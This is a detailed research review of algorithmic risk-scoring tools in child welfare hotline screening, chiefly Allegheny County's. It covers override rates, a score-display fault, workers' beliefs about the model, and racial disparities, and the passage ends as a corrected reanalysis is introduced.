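Oregon tried to address racial bias within its screening model by including a fairness correction, a statistical adjustment meant to spread the model's errors more evenly across racial groups. If recorded placement rates differ between two groups, an imperfect model generally can't have equal error rates for both and also give the same score to families with the same estimated risk. Oregon had to choose between these goals, and a screener could not have told from the score alone which one the state had chosen. Despite the correction, the state stopped using the tool in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately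 affect Black families.

Illinois's Rapid Safety Feedback program used a private contractor's model to flag children at risk of death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2017 that the program had given more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or higher probability of death or serious injury, while several children died with little warning from the software. The agency's director ended the program that year, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much." When thousands of cases carry the most urgent warning, caseworkers can't use their discretion well because the warning no longer helps them choose between families.

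Researchers in Denmark developed a decision support tool to help municipal caseworkers assess reports of concern about children. Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024) and advised against using it. They found inconsistent scores and information leakage, meaning the model had access during development to information it should not have had, which made it look more accurate than it was. They also found that it discriminated by age, tending to score older children higher than younger ones in otherwise similar circumstances.

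The age finding is serious because the youngest children are the most likely to die of maltreatment. Allegheny partly guards against this kind of error by excluding any family with a child under 7 from its low-risk protocol, so a baby's low score can't trigger a preset decision to close the call. But the screener still sees the baby's score if it is the highest in the family, and a tired screener may find a green 4 reassuring.

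### Should investigators see the score?

In Allegheny County, investigators, caseworkers who later handle the case, and the courts never see the score. The county told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that it withholds the score from investigators to avoid biasing them. Knowing the score could lead an investigator to treat a messy kitchen as neglect if it was high, or to skip checking the bedrooms if it was low.

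Withholding the score from investigators also protects the model from a feedback loop. If high scores made investigators more likely to seek removal, more high-scoring children would enter placement, and the county would count those placements as evidence that the model was accurate. Developers who refitted the model on the new data would then build the effect into the next version. Withholding the score prevents this only after the screening decision, because the score still influences which families are investigated and therefore which children a court can remove.

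The score may be most useful to the people who visit the home, which is the argument for sharing it with them. By 2019 the county thought too many high-risk referrals ended without services or moved too slowly after it accepted them. It considered giving the score to the managers who decide how quickly an investigator goes out, using it to select cases for quality review, or letting it replace the risk assessment that the state requires. Five years later the county still did not give the score to investigators or caseworkers.

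Hiding the score from investigators may also keep workers from learning through experience when the model tends to be wrong, which they need to know to override it well. Before the tool was introduced, screeners in Allegheny did not find out what happened to the families they had sent for investigation or turned away. If that is still so, neither screeners nor investigators know both the score and what the visit revealed. The county has proposed giving screeners tailored feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse. This would fill part of the gap without showing investigators the score.

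Replacing the number with a label hides information from screeners too. A label is harder to misread than a rank, and it makes the policy clear to the screener. But a supervisor deciding whether to override the high-risk default would want to know whether the score was 18 or 20 and which child received it. In the ACLU's example, knowing which child it was might lead the investigator to ask about the 15-year-old, whom the caller had not mentioned.

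### Should a threshold preset the decision?

The argument for presetting starts from what screeners did without a score. The developers found that, before 2016, screeners closed the referrals of one in four of the highest-risk children and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1 percent led to placement. Just displaying a score may not change these decisions much. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they ignored mid-range scores and noticed very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by pointing out that the model relied too much on old history, and they rarely changed their decision.

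A default requires workers to take action if they disagree. In Allegheny, workers who close a high-risk referral also leave a written reason on file. The county presents its defaults as a moderate course, chosen out of concern that the score would otherwise have too much power. However, it had hoped the defaults would increase agreement with the model, and it concluded in 2019 that they had increased it very little.

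One objection to a default is that it spreads mistakes in the data. The reclassified mental health diagnoses changed how often some of the first version's variables appeared, and the county had no automatic check to catch the change. A screener who senses something odd can disregard a faulty score that is only advice, but if the score sets a default, a supervisor has to notice the fault and write a justification, on a hotline that makes more than 80 decisions a day.

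The county also has to decide where to set the cut-off. The high-risk protocol covered about 24 percent of referrals when the second version began. Between 2010 and 2019, the county investigated about 44 percent of the referrals over which it had discretion, so if supervisors had followed every high-risk default, the protocol would have accounted for roughly half of those investigations. Lowering the cut-off from 18 to 17 would increase that share and leave fewer investigations for families whose danger shows only in what the caller said. The model can't determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how many needless visits the county will accept to find one more child in danger.

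## When do screeners follow the score, and when do they override it?

The score changed which families Allegheny County investigated, but not how many. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared hotline decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with those from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls that the county had to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. Staff investigated about 45 percent of the rest in both periods, probably because the county was already doing as many investigations as it had the resources for.

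The researchers also calculated the scores that referrals made before the tool was introduced would have received. Staff had investigated 58 percent of those with a placement score of 18 or more, the level that triggered the default in the tool's first version. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of such referrals, and fewer of those with low and moderate scores than before.

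A fuller analysis that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2022 found a similar shift in a different selection of referrals, with higher investigation rates throughout. Before the tool, staff investigated 65 percent of the high-scoring referrals and 61 percent of the others. With the tool, they investigated 77 and 49 percent, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 28. An existing trend is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern had not changed between 2015 and the first half of 2016. Staff turnover is also unlikely, because decisions moved closer to the scores even among workers who had handled at least 500 referrals in each period.

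It is less clear whether the new mix of investigations was better. In the 2020 study, the share of investigated referrals that led the county to open a case rose from 18 to 21 percent, which suggests slightly fewer needless visits. A later evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared October 2019 to March 2021, when the second version of the tool was in use, with the period before any tool. Investigations rose by about 2 points, almost entirely among referrals under the high-risk protocol. But the chance that an investigated child's family would be accepted for services fell by 8 points, even though the investigated children had higher scores on average. This decline is weak evidence about whether staff were right to follow the score, because the pandemic and several policy changes happened in the same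 period, and acceptance also dropped after abuse reports, which were screened without the tool.

### Who closes a high-risk referral?

A screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral that the first version had flagged as high-risk. Published override rates count the flagged referrals that the county did not investigate, so they miss cases in which the supervisor refused the screener's request or the screener disagreed but did not ask. Screeners may therefore have disagreed with the default more often than the rates suggest.

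Four estimates come from the tool's early years. The lowest is from *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), whose findings Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarized in 2024. The others are from a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), and the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

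| Source | Period | Flagged referrals investigated | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Early use, published 2018 | About 75% | About 25% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 66% | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 63% | 37% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | 61% | 39% |

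Overrides seem to become more common down the table, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the periods overlap and the studies selected their referrals differently. The studies may also have treated field screens (preliminary checks on whether a referral needs an investigation) differently. Cheng and Chouldechova counted them as decisions not to investigate. For more recent years, the county has reported only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly."

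The default may have had little effect. In the 2022 analysis, a technical fault kept the high-risk flag from appearing on more than two-thirds of the referrals that should have carried it (1,958 of 2,849). Staff investigated these referrals at about the same rate as those where the flag appeared. Most still showed fairly high scores on the screen, so the score alone may have caused concern. But the same fault gives another reason to doubt that screeners were relying on the score.

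### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a mother with three earlier referrals could be scored as if she had none. The fault lasted until February 2019. Screeners did not know about it, but they could still open the correct records themselves.

Researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected inputs. The 2022 analysis included 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months. The displayed score matched the corrected one for only 22 percent of them. It was too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent. Most errors were small, but about one in ten exceeded five points.

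A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues used the mismatch to test whether screeners just followed the tool. If they did, they would investigate the same share of referrals at any given displayed score, whether that score was right or wrong. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, however, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Screeners were thus more likely to investigate families whose records suggested more risk than the displayed score did, and investigators often agreed that those families needed attention.

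Screeners responded less clearly when the displayed score was too high. They investigated these referrals about as often as those with a correct score, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated somewhat fewer. This difference makes sense because three earlier investigations in the file are a good reason to distrust a score of 6, while finding very little in the file is a weaker reason to dismiss a 17, which may reflect something the screener has missed. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

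It is unclear from investigation rates whether workers can recognize a mistaken flag. Staff investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged referrals, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals, and De-Arteaga and colleagues first read this as a sign that workers could. But the larger 2022 sample contained only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, so the margin of error around 57 percent is about 15 points in either direction, and the difference could easily be chance.

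In 2022 the researchers instead compared wrongly flagged referrals with similar ones that correctly had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged group, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance, but they are weak evidence that wrong flags led staff to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers may override wrong flags more often than correct ones and still follow too many of them.

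### Did screeners notice the mistakes?

The study shows that screeners did not follow the displayed score blindly, but not that they noticed anything wrong with it. Screeners who ignored the score and read the file would have made much the same pattern of decisions, because the corrected score summarizes what was in the file. The change in decisions after August 2016 is evidence that the tool had some influence, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool may have worked indirectly, by making workers pay more attention to family history.

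The errors were also not random. The fault mostly replaced real entries with zeros, so families with long records could lose much more data than families with no recorded history. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have differed from the others in ways that would have worried a screener whatever the score. The ideal check would apply the same fault to referrals from before the tool and see whether staff had already investigated the families whose scores it would have lowered more often than others. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so nobody has done this.

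A smaller problem with the corrected scores is that some mismatches arose because information changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the person who had allegedly harmed the child. If an investigation led to the change, the corrected score partly reflects the screening decision it is supposed to help judge. The researchers thought such changes affected the scores much less than the faulty queries did.

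De-Arteaga and colleagues also raised the possibility that screeners coped well because many of them had learned the job before the score existed. If so, screeners would cope less well as those workers left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who had started later and 49 temporary ones. Among referrals without a flag, a score that was too low was associated with nearly the same rise in the investigation rate in all three groups (13.8 points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior screeners and 14.0 for temporary staff), after adjusting for the displayed score and the details of the referral. But the junior screeners worked alongside experienced colleagues, so a hotline where nobody has worked without a score might do worse.

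### Same score, different screener

Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 and found that senior screeners investigated more families at every score than the two less experienced groups did. All three groups received referrals with similar scores, averaging 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two.

Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely. Among referrals with similar allegations, ages of the people involved and other recorded details, the investigation rate rose with each additional point on the score by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior screeners. Junior screeners were less likely to investigate than senior screeners, but the estimated gap narrowed from about 8 percentage points at a score of 5 to 7 at a score of 10 and 4 at a score of 20.

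For a family with a score of 10, the screener's experience mattered a good deal compared with the score. Getting a senior screener changed the chance of an investigation by 7 percentage points, the same difference that a senior screener's decisions would show between two referrals scored almost nine points apart. In a simpler analysis that adjusts only for the month and the supervisor, getting a senior screener was equivalent to a difference of about four points in the score. Either way, two parents with similar histories could face different chances of being investigated because their neighbors called on different shifts.

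Junior screeners handled 9,803 of the referrals in the study. If they had chosen investigation as readily as their senior colleagues, the county would have investigated roughly 580 more of those referrals over the three years, provided it had the staff. Some of those investigations might have found a child in danger, and others would have been needless. The number of each is unknown because the study had no reliable measure of which children were being maltreated.

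Case assignment may also explain part of the gap. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. If the complexity came from the caller's tone or an unrecorded detail, neither the score nor the other data would reflect it, and senior screeners would have had good reason to investigate more. But unless supervisors assigned cases this way very often, some of the gap probably comes from the screeners themselves.

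Where a flag requires supervisors to approve a closure, their review might even out these differences. Cheng and Chouldechova examined 1,494 flagged referrals. Once a referral was flagged, its exact score was no longer clearly related to the decision. When the score was too high, the county was about 5 percentage points less likely to investigate if a senior screener had handled the call, and there was no such drop for junior or temporary staff. Perhaps experienced screeners make a better case to their supervisors, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

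### A county where the score presets nothing

The most recent study of adherence, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), covers a large county in the western United States where screening teams have no default to override. It compares teams that met in the morning with teams that met in the afternoon, because after the tool's launch in December 2021 the county's software could display the score only to the morning teams. Each team had an hour for up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes each. Vaithianathan helped develop Allegheny's tool and so has an interest in how such models perform.

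The score had modest effects, mostly for lower-risk families. Teams that used it investigated fewer low-risk and medium-risk families, by about 9 points in the fullest analysis, but no more high-risk families, although the estimates of the reduction were imprecise. They also seemed to send more of the low-risk families they accepted to a less formal assessment, in which the caseworker makes no finding against a parent.

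The color of the risk category appears to have influenced decisions separately from the score. The screen showed the category beside the score, and its color changed from orange to red where "high" became "very high." Teams investigated families just above that line more often than those just below it, although their predicted risk was almost the same. Investigation rates did not jump at most of the other boundaries. This pattern fits Wildeman's finding that caseworkers mainly noticed extreme scores.

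The effects faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it, or that the model had become less accurate. They describe the agency's problem as an "adherence paradox," in which purely optional advice may change very little, so an agency that wants results has to build the advice into a rule. They discuss presuming that every high-risk referral needs an investigation unless the team explains why not. Allegheny's experience suggests that such a rule may have only a limited effect, since staff there declined to investigate more than a third of flagged referrals in three of the four estimates.

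The study's main weakness is that its timestamps were too unreliable to show which referrals had gone to morning teams before the tool was launched. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of their referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, though the average scores were the same. Without reliable figures from before the launch, nobody can tell how much of this 11-point gap already existed. The finding that the score reduced investigations of lower-risk families therefore depends heavily on statistical adjustments.

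### What can an override rate show?

Even screeners with excellent judgment could have an override rate of more than a third. In the second version's test data, slightly under half of the high-risk referrals ended in placement, so a screener who knew the outcomes in advance and investigated only those referrals would override more than half of the high-risk defaults. Investigating only those referrals is not the right target, because an investigation can help a family even when no placement follows.

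It is harder to show that Allegheny's overrides *were* good judgment. The best evidence concerns families whom staff investigated even though their scores were mistakenly low. The rates in the table measure the opposite decision, closing a referral despite a flag. In the 2022 analysis, 932 referrals had a flag, and only 41 of those flags were wrong. If staff closed flagged referrals at the rates found in 2020, they overrode the default about 320 times, and about 18 of those overrides corrected a technical mistake. In the other 300 or so, they closed a referral that the corrected score would also have flagged. We can't tell from the faulty-score study whether those closures were right.

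Distrust is another possible explanation. Chouldechova and colleagues had screeners rate each referral from 1 to 3 for risk and again for the threat to the child's safety. Decisions followed the product of the two ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score, so screeners evidently put more weight on their own assessment. But the person who gave the ratings also recommended the decision, and may have chosen ratings to match it, as some workers do with SDM forms. Outright distrust also fits poorly with the large shift toward high-scoring referrals after the tool was introduced.

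Habit probably accounts for some overrides. Senior screeners followed the score less closely than junior screeners did, as one would expect of people who had developed their own methods. De-Arteaga and colleagues also examined seven workers who had each handled at least 500 referrals before and after the launch. Four moved closer to the score once they could see it. The other three's decisions had already matched it fairly well and changed little except in the highest-risk cases.

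Workload affects overrides partly because a county can investigate only a limited number of referrals. If it can investigate 45 of every 100 and uses 20 of those places for low-scoring families whose callers described something alarming, only 25 remain for everyone else, and some high-scoring families will go without a visit even if the screener believes the score. Day-to-day pressure seems less important. Staff investigated a somewhat larger share of referrals during the school year, when teachers' reports add to the number of calls, than at other times, although the scores were similar. If heavy call volume were the main reason for closing cases, that share should have fallen. Pressure can also lower the override rate, since some Allegheny screeners told interviewers they were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

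A low override rate is also hard to interpret. The three workers whose decisions already matched the score would have recorded few overrides, and a manager might have concluded that they relied on the tool, although it had barely affected their decisions. To separate agreement from influence, an agency would have to record each screener's recommendation before showing the score, then check how often the recommendation changes.

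## What do workers and models each know, and how does a score change judgment?

A screener who disagrees with a score may have heard something on the phone that the county's records don't contain. The screener may also have misread the family or be answering a different question than the developers intended. Override rates don't show which explanation applies, so some researchers have watched screeners work and asked for their reasons.

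For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny's hotline. Over two visits, they watched screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation that used the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. The workers thought aloud as they decided. This is good evidence of how these workers reasoned, but the researchers did not follow the families to see who was right.

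### What each side has to go on

Screeners pay attention to who is calling and why. In Allegheny, they considered whether a run of calls came from parents reporting each other during a dispute, or whether a caller had misunderstood another culture's habits. One screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. In another case, workers overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller was worried about a visiting relative, whom the tool did not account for.

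Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, used similar knowledge in the meetings Wildeman studied. They considered which parent the child lived with and whether the family was already getting counseling. They generally trusted reports from doctors and police and repeatedly doubted those from divorcing parents and young children. These rules of thumb can mislead, since a young child may be the only witness.

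The model's advantage is that it draws on long histories and treats them consistently. Douglas County's version uses 460 variables from child welfare and public benefit records, and its developers fitted it to cases from the rest of the Denver area. It can therefore provide a base rate, the share of families with similar records whose children later went into placement. Screeners rarely get enough feedback to estimate this rate themselves. But the model has no information about what the caller has just described.

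### When should each one move the decision?

Suppose a neighbor reports that a four-year-old boy often plays outside alone in the evening. The neighbor can't give dates and keeps bringing up an argument about parking. The records show three earlier calls in two years and an older half-sister in foster care. The family scores 17, so in Allegheny the screener and supervisor make the decision.

These figures are also invented. If the county investigated every family with a record like this one, it would find a child in serious danger in 20 percent of them. Among families with almost no record, the figure would be 2 percent. A vague complaint like the neighbor's is half as likely to come in about a dangerous home as about a safe one. A detailed account, in which the caller found the boy on a busy road and his mother unconscious, is ten times as likely to come in about a dangerous home as about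 a safe one. Multiplying the odds from the records by the ratio from the call combines the two kinds of evidence. The neighbor's complaint turns odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) into 1 to 8 (11 percent).

| Chance of serious danger | Vague complaint | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Long record | 11% | 71% |
| Almost no record | 1% | 17% |

If the agency investigates whenever the chance is above 10 percent, it will investigate every family in the table except the one with a vague complaint and almost no record. For that family, either a more specific complaint or a longer record would be enough to change the decision.

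The screener can also find out what the records mean. If the same neighbor made all three earlier calls, they add little to today's complaint and 20 percent is too high for this family. If the calls came from a school, a clinic and a grandmother, it may be too low. But the screener needs evidence about this particular family, not just a general suspicion that feuds inflate scores, because the average already includes feuding families.

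### Guessing what is in the score

A screener has to know what the score already includes to combine the evidence this way. Most of Allegheny's workers knew very little about this. They remembered learning to run the tool, but few recalled anyone explaining its variables or weights. The county publishes technical reports about the model, but it deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would alter entries to get the score they wanted.

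The workers tried to figure out for themselves how the tool scored families. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with each other, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a family member to compare the results. Kawakami and colleagues checked some of the workers' beliefs against the published model.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | Correct |
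| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| Public benefit records raise the score | Out of date, since the county had dropped them |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018 |
| More people on the referral raise the score | Correct for parents and alleged perpetrators, but the weights for the number of children were negative |

The workers may have been right about large families after all, because the tool displays the highest score of any child.

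Wrong guesses about what a model uses can lead to bad overrides. Douglas County's workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but their model did not use parents' criminal records. A worker who discounts a score of 17 because of a parent's old conviction would be correcting for a factor the model did not include. These workers had completed three hours of mandatory training, but some admitted they had not read the materials, so training alone may not prevent such mistakes.

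Confusion also led workers to distrust the tool. One Allegheny supervisor reran it and saw a score fall from 14 to 7, though nothing in the referral appeared to have changed. A screener said that using the tool without knowing what data it used was like having religious faith.

### Does the score change anyone's mind?

Douglas County's teams discussed each referral before opening the score. In transcripts covering 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams with access to the tool, Wildeman found two decisions that changed because of a high score, both toward investigating. One referral alleged physical abuse and scored 16, and the other alleged sexual abuse and scored 20.

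There was no clear statistical association between scores and decisions, which Wildeman takes as further evidence that the scores seldom led workers to reconsider. But if workers and the model were judging the same risk in a similar way, decisions should have tracked the scores even if the scores had no influence. The lack of a clear association may mean that workers and the model were responding to different things. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since it is compatible with ten extra points raising the odds of an investigation by about 80 percent or cutting them by more than half.

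Many of Allegheny's workers also said that the score played a small part in their decisions. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of it. The researchers then watched this screener see a high score and switch from closing a referral to investigating it. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the level that would have preset the decision. Workers' accounts of their own independence are thus a poor guide to the tool's influence.

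All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One screener found it useful for reports of dirty homes, where it was hard to separate risk to the child from the screener's own standards of housekeeping. Using the score this way is sensible, because a base rate should matter most when the other evidence is weak.

Other workers went along with the score because they felt watched. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but they sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one, and some said they had followed the default against their own judgment. Investigators then complained to supervisors about needless cases, but they couldn't see the scores that had prompted those cases.

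Managers have good reason to review these overrides, since a closed referral may leave a child in danger. But a review that counts only overrides gives workers a reason to follow a score they believe is wrong. Workers could write comments about suspected errors, but they said the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some stopped writing them. The county therefore lost information about the model's mistakes from the people best placed to notice them.

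### Present danger and future placement

Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts placement over two years. One supervisor's example of a score that looked wrong was a high score for a truant 15-year-old who had a long history of public services but was in no immediate danger. The county wanted the tool's longer view to complement workers' focus on the present. Some workers accepted this in principle but didn't know how to combine the two, and others thought long-term risk had no place in the decision.

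In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score is calculated without the facts of the current referral, so workers can't answer the legal question from the score alone. That question is whether the alleged conduct harmed a child or created a substantial risk of imminent harm.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a framework for separating these kinds of disagreement. Let *Y\** be the outcome the worker cares about, such as serious harm in the near future, and *Y* the recorded outcome the model predicts, such as placement. Let *X* be the administrative records and *Z* the facts available only to the worker. The model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), and the worker tries to judge P(*Y\** = 1 | *X*, *Z*). These probabilities can differ because the worker has more information or because the outcomes are different. In the invented referral, the screener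 may be right that there is an 11 percent chance of serious danger now, and the model may also be right that there is a 40 percent chance of placement within two years.

Guerdan and colleagues list five reasons why the recorded outcome can mislead: imperfect measurement of harm, the effects of the agency's own response, selective labels, past screeners' uneven choice of families to investigate, and unrecorded facts that affected both the decision and the outcome.

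Testing the model on new cases doesn't solve these problems, because *Y\** is not in the data. A model with a high AUC ranks families well by placement, but it may not rank them well by danger. The same problem appears in the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova, in which a model predicts placement perfectly. A screener using that model would know that the boy was going into foster care in 18 months, but not whether he was safe tonight or whether a visit could prevent the placement. He might even be placed because his mother had died of an illness that nobody had diagnosed at the time of the screening.

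The framework shows that a worker and a model can disagree without either being wrong, but a worker could use the same argument to excuse any override. The agency doesn't record the worker's target either. A worker who focuses on immediate safety can miss neglect that harms a child slowly without causing a crisis. Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking predictions against several outcomes, such as hospital visits, new referrals and acceptance for services. An agency could check workers' decisions the same way, although each of those outcomes is also an imperfect measure of danger.

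### Would a better screen help?

In a follow-up study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 workers from the same hotline ten ideas for changing the tool. Not every worker saw every idea, and some ideas were only prompts for discussion. The table gives the workers' reactions to five of the ideas.

| Idea | Workers who thought it would help |
|---|---|
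| Show which facts the model used and which it left out | 6 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Let workers add or remove facts or people and see a new score | 8 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The most popular idea would let a screener leave a dead relative, or a father's jail term from ten years ago, out of the calculation. It would also invite the kind of adjustment that some workers make on SDM forms. The workers suggested safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both scores and requiring a written reason. Even with these safeguards, nobody would know how well the adjusted score predicted placement, because the developers fitted the weights to records that included old jail terms and distant relatives.

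Workers disagreed more about being shown similar cases. One supervisor objected that another family's case was irrelevant to the case at hand. *Sibyl*'s developers had dropped a display of this kind for related reasons. *Sibyl* reports that screeners feared it would lead to biased decisions or self-fulfilling prophecies, though county officials thought it could help them investigate odd predictions afterwards. The supervisor's objection goes too far, since workers also compare cases when they draw on experience. But three matched families are a poor substitute for a base rate drawn from thousands of cases, and they are easier to remember.

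There is a stronger argument for warning workers about missing data. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioral problems whose score was low, probably because another county had provided the child's services and Allegheny had no record of them. Workers preferred the idea of an alert for unusual cases like this one to a curve showing the score's statistical uncertainty. Some said they would ignore the curve.

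These are opinions about sketches, and a display that workers like may not improve their decisions. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested a related idea with 664 members of the public. Participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses with help from a model that lacked some of the facts they could see. They learned the true price after each of only the first 12 houses. The three experimental conditions differed in whether and when participants were prompted to think about the facts the model lacked.

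People who were reminded of the missing facts while making their predictions were more likely to combine the model's figure with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate overall. In all three conditions, people with the model did better than the model alone. Among participants with less experience of house prices, learning about the missing facts only during training made predictions worse. Continued reminders reduced this harm.

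The result is a reason to test such prompts before installing them, particularly at a hotline with many new screeners, but it doesn't show whether they would work there. Participants read the missing fact about a house on a screen, whereas a screener must judge from a conversation whether a caller is frightened, vindictive or mistaken. Participants also practiced with correct answers, which screeners rarely get.

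Feedback could supply some of that practice, but the hotline's workers disputed what should count as a correct answer. One screener pointed out that the purpose of an investigation is often to avoid placement, so a child who stays safely at home could count as a success. A supervisor proposed counting only outcomes within 90 days, because later events may have little to do with the original call. Others feared managers would use the feedback to punish them. A county that wants its screeners to learn from feedback will have to agree with them on the measure, and probably keep individual results out of performance reviews.

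### Teaching a model from workers' agreement

Another remedy is to change the model instead of the screen. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes learning from cases where experts reliably make the same decision. Workers may agree, for example, that some families with a history of substance abuse need a visit even though placement is unlikely. A model trained only to predict placement would treat most of those visits as unnecessary.

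The difficulty is that an agency usually records one screener's decision on each referral, so nobody can see directly whether others would have agreed. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts what past screeners decided from the facts in the records.
2. Estimate how strongly each screener's past decisions affect a given prediction. The calculation uses influence functions, which approximate how a prediction would change if a past case counted for slightly more. If a confident prediction depends on many screeners, they probably agree about such cases. If it depends mostly on one, it may reflect only that person's habits.
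3. Where agreement seems likely, use the predicted human decision as the outcome for the final model to learn. Elsewhere, keep the recorded outcome, such as placement.

The second step matters because referrals don't reach screeners at random. If one person handles nearly all the truancy calls, a model could predict the decisions on those calls very well, but that wouldn't show that different screeners agree.

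This approach could bring the model's target closer to the workers' own, and it uses decisions the agency has already recorded. But it assumes that agreement among screeners reflects good judgment. If every screener overreacts to a parent's past drug use, the method will build that mistake into later scores as if it were knowledge. It also learns only from patterns in the records, so it can't recover what screeners heard in a caller's voice. An agency would need to check the revised scores against outcomes that neither screeners nor investigators control.

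### Changing the work around the score

*Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) draws on a two-year ethnography of how algorithms affected everyday casework at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which reports on the same fieldwork, argues that time pressure and scarce resources determine how workers carry out a decision, so an experiment with an isolated task can miss what matters most. One tool became more useful to caseworkers, but only after the agency's leaders invested heavily in changing how decisions were made around it. A county with a tight budget therefore has reason not to expect much from a new tool alone.

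Without such changes, workers may put their effort into managing the tool. Earlier research by Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers altered their entries in an assessment because they saw no other way to regain control of the decision. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared another risk assessment, known as WARM, with caseworkers' written notes and found large discrepancies in how they described family risk. An analyst who used only the scores would therefore see these families differently from how their caseworkers described them, though the comparison doesn't show which account was more accurate.

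The long-term effect on skill is harder to establish. Allegheny's workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, and said they had fewer critical discussions about its behavior. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners followed the score more closely, and they warn agencies with high turnover to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff. None of this research measured whether workers' judgment got worse.

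Douglas County workers discuss the referral before opening the score, which gives new workers a chance to form their own judgment. Stating that judgment to colleagues may also make them defend it, which could help explain why Wildeman found only two changed decisions.

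## Do overrides narrow or widen racial disparities?

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the referrals to its hotline involve a Black child. Scores computed from the county's records tend to be higher for Black families, so workers who override them could narrow the racial gap in investigations. They could also widen it by giving white families the benefit of the doubt more often.

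Two studies of this hotline compare the same decisions with different alternatives, so both can be right even though their findings seem to conflict. One found that workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced, while the other found that the tool reduced the disparity workers had been producing.

### Workers compared with the score alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, simulated what would have happened if the first version of the tool had made every discretionary decision by itself. The simulated policy was to investigate every referral with a score of 15 or more, which the tool's display labeled high risk, and close the rest. This cut-off produced about as many investigations as workers had ordered. The researchers used recalculated scores because a fault had caused the tool to show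 workers some wrong ones.

From August 2016 to May 2018, workers investigated 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 percentage points. Under the simulated policy, they would have investigated 71 and 51 percent, a gap of 20 points.

Shortly before the paper came out, the county warned the researchers about errors in their data, including errors in children's ID numbers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected records and new rules for excluding cases.

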